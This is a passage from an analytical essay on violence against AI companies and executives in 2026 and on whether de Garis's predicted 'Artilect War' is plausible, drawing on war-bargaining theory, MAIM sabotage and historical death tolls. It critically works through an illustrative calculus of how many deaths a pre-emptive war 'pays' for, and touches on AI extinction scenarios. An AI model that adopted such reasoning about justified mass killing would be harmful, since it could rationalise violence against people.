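| 6 April | Home of an Indianapolis councillor | Thirteen bullets hit the house | Local harm from a data centre |
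| 10 April | Home of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | A firebomb set a gate alight | Fear of human extinction |
| April | At or near Altman's home | Someone fired shots | Unknown |
| 15 September | Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and an AI company nearby | Vandals broke windows and sprayed graffiti | Unknown, perhaps general hostility to technology |

The table leaves out the killings linked to the group that Ziz LaSota allegedly led, because the dead included a landlord and a border patrol agent, who had nothing to do with building AI.

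### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

The attack on Altman's home is the closest so far to what de Garis predicted. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a firebomb at the house in San Francisco, set an outside gate alight and ran away. Authorities allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. They said he had written about the danger AI posed to humanity and had travelled to California intending to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports no injuries.

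Less than an hour later, Moreno-Gama allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses, and told the security guards that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). If this is true, it is much stronger evidence of a plan to kill than the burnt gate alone.

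Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Federal law classifies a firebomb as a firearm, which probably explains the second charge. California prosecutors also charged him with attempted murder, to which he pleaded not guilty.

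His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been having an acute mental health crisis. The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July, Ward said he had been experiencing acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, but Ward was not asking for it at that stage. The court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

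Someone with psychosis may still have a Terran motive and choose a target because of an idea that many healthy people share. But if the defence is right, the case is weaker evidence of how people who fear extinction normally behave, since almost none of them have attacked anyone.

A second incident followed within days. KTVU's *FBI raids home connected to suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail attack* mentions a separate investigation into shots fired "at or near" Altman's home. Altman may have been the target, but the location alone does not establish that or whether the shooter cared about superhuman AI.

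### Shots at a councillor's home

The attack on the Indianapolis councillor's house came four days before the one on Altman's. Investigators reportedly found a note there reading "No Data Centers", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. The Project, a non-profit that studies extremist groups, stresses that courts have yet to decide the facts of either April case and that two incidents do not amount to a movement.

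Based on the note, the best guess is that the motive was a local grievance, because the councillor had supported a data centre and had no role in designing AI. But the note was only three words long and gave no reason for the objection, so it could have come from a neighbour worried about water or from someone worried about extinction.

De Garis imagined attacks on scientists and company heads, who know they are working on something momentous. A city councillor who votes to rezone a field may never have thought about superhuman AI. If local politicians become regular targets, more people will be in danger than de Garis expected, and a smaller share of them will be Cosmists.

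Most confrontations over data centres do not involve weapons. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, notes that US police have arrested scores of people who protested at local meetings or defied the officials running them. Shouting after a chairman has called for order may be illegal, but it is much less serious than shooting at a house.

Lawful opposition has also cost the industry far more than violence has. Wilkins cites an estimate that, by mid-August, opposition and other social risks threatened about $130 billion of American data-centre investment. The two April attacks damaged a gate and left some bullet holes. Opponents who want fewer data centres therefore have a practical reason to go to planning meetings instead of turning to violence, as long as they still sometimes win there.

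### Broken windows in Montreal

At about 11.45 p.m. on 15 September, roughly ten people attacked the offices of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. They smashed several windows and sprayed graffiti on the walls, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Mila had helped organise a large AI conference that was due to open in Montreal hours later, so the vandals may have chosen the date for publicity.

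Vandals also damaged a nearby building belonging to an AI company. Wilkins describes both offices as "ransacked", but police reported only graffiti and damaged windows. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman near the scene, questioned her and released her without conditions.

One piece of graffiti called for people to burn data centres, which could express fear of extinction, anger about electricity or a wish to be rid of modern technology. Mila would be an odd target for a Terran, because its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is one of the most prominent people warning that AI could escape human control. He also signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The vandals may not have known this, or may have regarded all AI researchers as enemies.

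The Montreal attack involved the most people of any attack on AI offices or homes in the table, but it was also the least dangerous. The ten people arrived together at midnight, so they must have done some planning. The Vulkangruppe's arson in Berlin did far more harm, but none of the cables it damaged belonged to an AI company.

### One Terran case out of five

Of the five incidents in the table, one fits the Terran motive, one was apparently about local harm, and one about technology in general. The other two have no established motive, and none of the five was clearly about jobs.

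The absence of attacks over jobs is surprising, because far more people worry about work than about data centres in their neighbourhood. The Soufan Center (2025) cited a Gallup finding that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and listed employment among the concerns that might lead to violence. Perhaps most of the job losses have yet to happen. Workers may also find it hard to tell whether they lost their jobs because of AI, a weak economy or a bad manager, whereas people who oppose a data centre know where to find it.

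Five incidents are too few to show which motive will become most common. Two more attacks by people who fear extinction would make fear of extinction the most common motive, and new evidence about the unexplained cases could too. Motives are often this uncertain. In *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, could link only 35 incidents, or 48 per cent of the total, to an extremist ideology or a subculture that celebrates violence for its own sake. The motives in the rest were unknown or unclear.

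The same review attributed six incidents in 2025 to supporters of Islamic State and three to white supremacists. The United States had an alleged murder attempt and a shooting connected with AI within four days in April 2026, so similar counts could soon include anti-AI violence alongside much older causes. That would reflect how few attacks most causes inspire in a year as much as the strength of feeling against AI.

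### How earlier causes turned violent

Other causes have become violent in different ways. After the US Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion in 1973, opponents soon began attacking clinics, but none of them murdered a doctor for performing abortions until 1993. Anti-abortion extremists have killed at least 11 people since then. The killers believed they were preventing the deaths of enormous numbers of innocent people, and de Garis's Terrans justify killing Cosmists in the same way.

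Radical environmentalists mostly attacked property rather than people. The Earth Liberation Front did millions of dollars of damage when it burned buildings at a Colorado ski resort in 1998, but its arson campaign in the United States killed nobody. Arrests in the mid-2000s broke up its most destructive cell. The group's members also believed the planet was at stake, so believing in a catastrophe does not by itself lead people to kill.

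The alleged attempt on Altman's life came less than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. That is much faster than the escalation over abortion, though it is only one case and the defendant has not been convicted. A sustained campaign would involve more attackers, a shared strategy, and money or hiding places provided by people who did not take part in the attacks. The April attacks show none of these so far.

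### Violent posts and violent acts

The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) studies how extremists use the internet. Its *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), by Jordyn Abrams, distinguishes people whose main aim is to destroy AI or the whole industrial system from existing extremists who use hostility to technology to support another cause. Abrams argues that social media posts can lead people towards violence with either motive, because the posts start from real grievances about AI and then offer an extremist explanation for them.

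The argument rests on selected examples, which can show that extremists use such material to recruit, but not how many readers they persuade. A teenager might watch dozens of videos about smashing machines and never do anything violent.

Abrams also cites research that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This evidence is more systematic, but distrust of government might make people both fear technology and approve of violence, in which case calming their fear of AI would change little. Telling a researcher that violence is justified also takes far less commitment than carrying it out.

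The Soufan Center found hundreds of threatening posts about AI and data centres but judged these to be a small fraction of the discussion, according to the Counter Extremism Project. According to the Soufan Center's 2026 analysis, many people writing about AI were angry that companies and governments seemed indifferent to its effects and that nobody had asked the public. Such anger is common among people who would never hurt anyone.

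Suppose 500 people post threats in a year and one of them later attacks someone. Anyone who expected all 500 to attack would be wrong about 499 of them, and would still miss an attacker who had posted nothing. Some threats are jokes, one angry person can post fifty of them, and some people who post them live thousands of miles from the nearest target.

The Counter Extremism Project recommends looking instead for signs such as a specific target, scouting, the means to attack and movement towards action. The allegations against Moreno-Gama include several of these signs, including the list of addresses and the journey from Texas. They are much rarer than angry posts, and a person who merely dislikes AI has little reason to show them.

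### How campaign groups deal with violence

Stop AI is a group that wants a permanent ban on superhuman AI. In November 2025, five months before the attack on Altman's home, it said that one of its members had assaulted a colleague in a dispute over money and had renounced non-violence. Other members feared that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies, so they told the police and warned the companies. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices.

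In de Garis's scenario, Terrans who oppose violence do little to stop those who favour it. In this case, the people closest to his definition of a Terran reported a suspected threat to the companies they were campaigning against. A group that tells the police about its own members is poorly suited to running a secret sabotage campaign. However, someone who leaves such a group is no longer around the people most likely to notice a change in his behaviour.

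Pause AI also requires its protests to be peaceful. Both groups have practical as well as moral reasons to avoid violence. Killing one chief executive would not stop the work, because several companies are trying to build superhuman AI. The public might also blame everyone who had called AI dangerous, and campaigners need public support to get a treaty, which could bind all the companies.

Some people who fear extinction support the use of force, but only by governments. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that countries should agree to stop training the largest models and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. He has said he was proposing a way to enforce international law, and he has rejected violence by individuals. Similarly, most people who support having an army do not support assassinations by private individuals. But this distinction may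 not deter someone who has given up on governments.

### Guards, hidden badges and monitoring

De Garis was right that AI companies would tighten their security, but not all of it is a response to Terrans. Meta spent about $27 million on security for Mark Zuckerberg and his family in 2024, largely because he is rich, famous and widely disliked. The murder of the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024 frightened executives in many industries.

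OpenAI's response in November 2025 is a better example, because it followed a specific alleged threat from an opponent of superhuman AI. The company kept employees indoors and advised them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo. These precautions protected ordinary employees, whom de Garis largely overlooked when he predicted bodyguards for leading researchers.

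Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists. A company whose staff might face attack has good reason to look for threats, but tracking every activist would produce the same kind of false alarms as police monitoring of complaints about electricity bills.

Data centres are harder to protect than offices because other organisations own much of the equipment they depend on. The Counter Extremism Project says the police, a utility and a data-centre operator may each have only some of the information needed to recognise a plot. It wants them to share information about threats. It also wants companies to disclose how much water and power they will use and to give residents a real chance to object.

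### Violence by supporters of AI

The cases above are all attacks by opponents of AI or by people whose motives are unclear. De Garis forecast a war between two sides, which would also require AI's supporters, his "Cosmists", to organise violence, for example by forming armed groups to protect laboratories or by killing campaigners. A scuffle outside an office would not be enough, even if an AI enthusiast started it.

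The pressure on opponents described so far has come through institutions. Police have arrested protesters, companies have hired guards, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind the groups. Some of them called the subpoenas intimidation. A subpoena can frighten a small organisation and cost it money it cannot spare, but the organisation can challenge the subpoena in court.

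Supporters of AI have little reason to use violence while companies can build what they like and rely on the police for protection. Whether Cosmists would fight will become clear only if a government tries to close the laboratories, and some laboratory employees might then look for other jobs instead of fighting.

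## Whether the arguments for a full-scale war hold up

De Garis gave two arguments that bitter politics and scattered attacks would escalate into a war that killed billions. The first was that Terrans would have to strike before artilects existed. This describes a real cause of war, but it fits a small war much better than the enormous one he predicted. The second was that major wars were growing steadily deadlier, a claim that rests on three points on a graph.

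### The closing window

War destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why enemies who know this don't agree to a settlement that gives each side roughly what it would have got by fighting. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but one cannot trust the other to keep the deal once it grows stronger.

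He used 1914 as an example. German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have promised not to push Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia could have broken the promise, and Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with it. The promise would therefore have been worthless, so Germany had a reason to risk war early even if everyone involved was rational and well informed.

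Terrans would be in a similar position. A Cosmist company might promise to stop at a safe level of intelligence, but if it broke the promise, its artilects could protect it from punishment. The Terrans would also have more to fear than Germany did, because they expect extermination rather than the kind of peace that Fearon's weakening state fears it will have to accept later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a change in power has to be to cause war. Suppose waiting reduces the weakening side's chance of winning by Δ, and war destroys a share d of the prize. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the weakening side attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d. For a war that destroys a tenth of the prize, Δ has to be more than about 11 percentage points.

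Suppose, for illustration, that the Terrans have an even chance of winning before artilects exist and no chance afterwards. Powell's condition then holds only if the war would destroy less than a third of the prize. A war that killed 3 billion of the world's 8 billion people would destroy more than a third, if lives are a fair measure of the prize.

However, Powell's model probably understates the Terrans' motive for war. It assumes that a later war would still harm the stronger side, which would therefore concede something to the weaker side to avoid one. Artilects that could kill everyone without effort would not have that reason to make concessions.

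### When a deal is possible

A slow change in power makes a deal easier, because neither side loses much by waiting another year. The side gaining power can also limit its own gains so that its rival has less reason to attack. Fearon points out that European powers used to expect a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. An AI company could similarly keep its computers where inspectors could switch them off.

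The risk of war also depends on where the two sides set a limit on machine intelligence. Powell found that a single concession can cause a war if it gives the other side a sudden military advantage, as handing over a mountain pass might. A cap just below the level at which machines begin to improve themselves would create a similar risk, since one small violation could give the violator a decisive advantage. A much lower cap would give inspectors time to react.

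Having somebody who can enforce the deal helps most. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to an open gunfight. With an effective sheriff, they can leave each other alone. Cosmists and Terrans in the same country already have an enforcer, because a court can order a laboratory to close and send the police if it refuses. Rival governments have nobody above them, so the closing window is more dangerous between countries than within one.

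Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself, and thought it mostly makes other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in 1914 apparently thought the advantage was very large, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until that summer.

### When a first strike would "pay"

De Garis did not work out how many deaths the Terrans' reasoning would justify, so the calculation here is an illustration.

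Let p be the chance that artilects would kill all 8 billion people if nobody stopped the Cosmists, and q the chance that a strike would permanently prevent artilects from being built. The strike then saves an expected 8 billion × p × q lives. By the Terrans' reasoning, war is worth fighting if it kills fewer people than that.

| Deaths in the war | pq must exceed | If q is one half, p must exceed |
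|---|---|---|
| 5 million | about 0.0006 | about 0.13% |
| 80 million | 0.01 | 2% |
| 1 billion | 0.125 | 25% |
| 3 billion | 0.375 | 75% |
| 4 billion | 0.5 | 100%, which is impossible |

A Terran who put p at 5 per cent and q at one half could justify a war that killed almost 200 million people, but not one that killed 3 billion. Terrans therefore have less reason to start the war the more firmly they believe de Garis's prediction that it would kill billions.

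The Terrans might start a war anyway because they expected it to be short. In 2008 de Garis wrote that a purge killing millions was only "the Terran plan". Cosmists would have good reason to hide their weapons, which would make the Terrans overconfident. Japan hid its army's strength from Russia before the two went to war in 1904, and Russian leaders refused to compromise partly because they thought Japan would not dare attack.

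In de Garis's 2001 story, the asteroid colonists reveal their weapon before the fighting, so the Terrans know how destructive a war would be. De Garis then moves from the stand-off to war by writing, "Imagine now that a war does break out", without explaining why the threat no longer deters the Terrans.

If Terrans also valued the lives of a trillion people not yet born, pq would have to exceed only about 0.003 to justify a war that killed 3 billion. This is the best defence of the first-strike argument, though a war on that scale would also prevent many future births and might cause the extinction it was meant to avoid.

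### Objections to the calculation

The calculation compares war with doing nothing, although Terrans could try laws and inspections first. If inspections had a 40 per cent chance of preventing artilects and war had a 50 per cent chance, war would add only ten percentage points. A war that killed 5 million people would then be worthwhile only if p exceeded about 0.6 per cent, instead of 0.13 per cent, and a war that killed 3 billion could never be worthwhile.

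*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes only after all diplomacy had failed, and would require the use of force to end once the threat was gone. The draft treats the danger as seriously as a Terran would, but it aims to stop projects, not to exterminate the people who believe in them.

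By de Garis's own account, q is also very low. He expected defeated Cosmists to regroup every few decades until they won, so a Terran victory would only delay them. He also worried that somebody might build an artilect in a basement. The Terrans' chances are better today than he feared, because companies train the most capable models in huge data centres that are hard to hide. But if the data centres were bombed, thousands of engineers would still know how to train such models, and computers may become cheap enough for smaller groups to try again.

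Many people would reject the whole calculation because they think it is wrong to kill people based on a guess about the future. De Garis compared the Terrans to someone who shoots a burglar, but the burglar is already attacking the family and there is no time to call the police. An engineer whose work has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in twenty years poses no such immediate threat, so the Terrans would have time to go to the authorities. The calculation can also justify almost anything. For example, a Cosmist who believes that one artilect is worth more than all of humanity could use it to defend a war against the Terrans.

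### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply a similar argument to governments. A government has reason to sabotage a rival's project if it fears that the rival will lose control of a superintelligence or use it to dominate everyone else. If each government knows that the other would do this, neither will rush to build superintelligence. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

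The sabotage could begin with secret interference in a training run and progress to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort. Unlike the Terrans' first strike, the sabotage would target machines. The threat of it would work best if nobody ever had to carry it out. If the threat worked, nobody would build superintelligence in a race, which is much of what a Terran wants.

Critics doubt that governments could see enough of each other's work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's inventors admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the plan works only if rivals can detect some stage of progress and interrupt it in time. From the outside, a data centre training a superintelligence may look the same as one answering customers' questions, so a government could strike too late or destroy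 something harmless.

Better defences for AI projects might make rivals' threats against them more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, rivals would have no milder option than to threaten missile strikes.

The two governments may also disagree about who started the conflict. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues objected to threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". It replies that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. Each government could adopt the view that suits it and see its own attack as a response.

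In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that even very capable AI would not let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Each side could still retaliate, so both would still have a reason to avoid a major war.

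In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a president who wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise the country's nuclear weapons might attack to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no good way to measure how far ahead a rival's AI is. Two countries could therefore go to war with each expecting to win.

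Domestic politics could also make war more likely. Powell showed that a faction in power may prefer war to a settlement that would be better for the country, if winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power.

Governments have ways to reduce these risks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them. Rivals already certain that it would do so would be hard to persuade, but a promise might reassure those who were unsure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to show that halting the development of superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race, so an American sprint could make China the rival that Washington fears.

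*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's 1995 theory of war to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state builds it. The argument that one side must attack before it is too late is more believable here than in de Garis's forecast, because governments already have armies and no court can enforce a deal between them. But this war would be between countries that want powerful AI, or at least don't want to be without it, rather than between supporters and opponents of the technology.

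### A line through three wars

In a 2008 graph, de Garis put the number of deaths at 1 million in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extended the trend to "billions" in the late twenty-first century.

The arithmetic works if one accepts his figures. If the Second World War killed 75 million people, deaths rose 75-fold in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. The same rate of growth for another 145 years gives about 9 billion deaths in 2090, when the United Nations expects the world to have roughly 10 billion people. But the result depends heavily on the death toll used for the Second World War. A toll of 50 million gives about 4 billion deaths in 2090, while 100 million gives 17 billion, which is more than the expected population.

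His figure for the Napoleonic wars is also low, since historians usually estimate about 3 million to 6 million deaths. With 4 million, the line reaches about 2 billion in 2090.

De Garis left out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864 that killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people, at least as many as he gives for the First World War. If the death toll of the largest wars kept growing at the rate it did between 1864 (25 million) and 1945 (75 million), it would reach only about half a billion in 2090. But the rebellion also gives his forecast some support, because it was fought over a new religion and killed tens of millions of people when armies had only nineteenth-century weapons, though many died of hunger and disease. Its leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, and his followers fought to build a heavenly kingdom on Earth.

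The line fits the decades since 1945 badly. It passes through about 470 million deaths in 2000, but no war since 1945 has killed 10 million people. The deadliest, in Korea, Vietnam and Congo, each killed between one and five million by most estimates.

This does not prove that large wars are over. Using data on wars between states from 1823 to 2003, Aaron Clauset calculated in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could rule out luck. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined about 2,000 years of conflict and found no trend in the time between the worst wars. Bear Braumoeller found in *Only the Dead* (2019) that wars are about as likely to escalate as they were two centuries ago.

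These studies count against the view that war is dying out, but they don't support de Garis's upward trend either. They describe many small wars and a few very large ones, in no predictable order. In Clauset's data, wars that exceed a given death toll are only about three times as common as wars that exceed ten times that toll. The next major war could therefore be far worse than any before it, or much smaller than the last.

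A major war could certainly kill billions of people. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. That danger comes from existing weapons and doesn't depend on de Garis's graph. He used the graph to argue that gigadeath is the "characteristic number" of deaths in any major war late this century, and three selected wars cannot establish that.

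Nuclear weapons would also be of little use in the planet-wide civil war he described in 2008, because Terrans and Cosmists would live in the same cities and a bomb would kill both.

### What would turn camps into armies

Rebels need somewhere to hide, a supply of weapons and people willing to fight for years. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Ethnic and religious diversity did little to predict where they broke out. Poverty, political instability and rough terrain were better predictors, probably because weak governments struggle to find and defeat small groups of rebels. The leading AI laboratories are mostly in places with strong governments and good roads, where a rebellion would probably be harder to sustain.

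Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min (2010) give grievances more weight. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, they found that ethnic groups were more likely to rebel if they had been shut out of government, especially if they had recently lost power. The witch-hunt de Garis imagined might give Cosmists a similar grievance. But people who agree about artilects don't have the home region and family ties that often help an ethnic group organise.

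A shortage of recruits might not prevent a war. Fearon and Laitin thought 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas could sustain one in the right conditions, and either camp could probably find that many somewhere in the world. It would be harder to keep them hidden, fed and armed without territory or a friendly government.

The American Civil War shows how much a government's involvement can affect the scale of a conflict. In October 1859 John Brown led about 20 men in a raid on the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start a revolt against slavery. Marines captured him within two days. Eighteen months later the dispute over slavery had become a war that killed roughly 700,000 soldiers. Southern state governments had by then joined the fight, with taxes, militias and a large territory, and this explains the difference in scale better than any rise in hatred between Americans. The attacks on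 AI companies and their supporters so far are much closer to Brown's raid than to the war.

A country that refused to join a worldwide ban on superhuman AI would have all these things from the start. De Garis considered such countries, but he expected an embargo and further disasters to persuade them to join. A war between one of them and the countries enforcing the ban is easier to imagine than a war with a group on an asteroid. Most of the soldiers in it would be conscripts or patriots with no strong opinion about superhuman AI.

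An army might also split. Suppose a president orders soldiers to close a laboratory that some generals consider essential to the country's defence, and part of the army refuses. Each side would have trained troops and heavy weapons within hours, and neither would have to build an army out of a popular movement.

Without a split like that, a Terran uprising might take too long. Powell cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. A laboratory two years from building superhuman AI could finish while the rebels were still fighting.

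More capable AI could weaken some of these obstacles. Fearon's 2025 chapter warns that AI might help individuals and small groups make biological weapons. A few people could then kill millions without an army, but such an attack would not be a war between two camps. Autonomous drones could also replace many recruits, which would favour whichever camp owned the factories. But that camp would still need somewhere to build and store the drones, and a government that was still in control could send forces there before the camp could use them.
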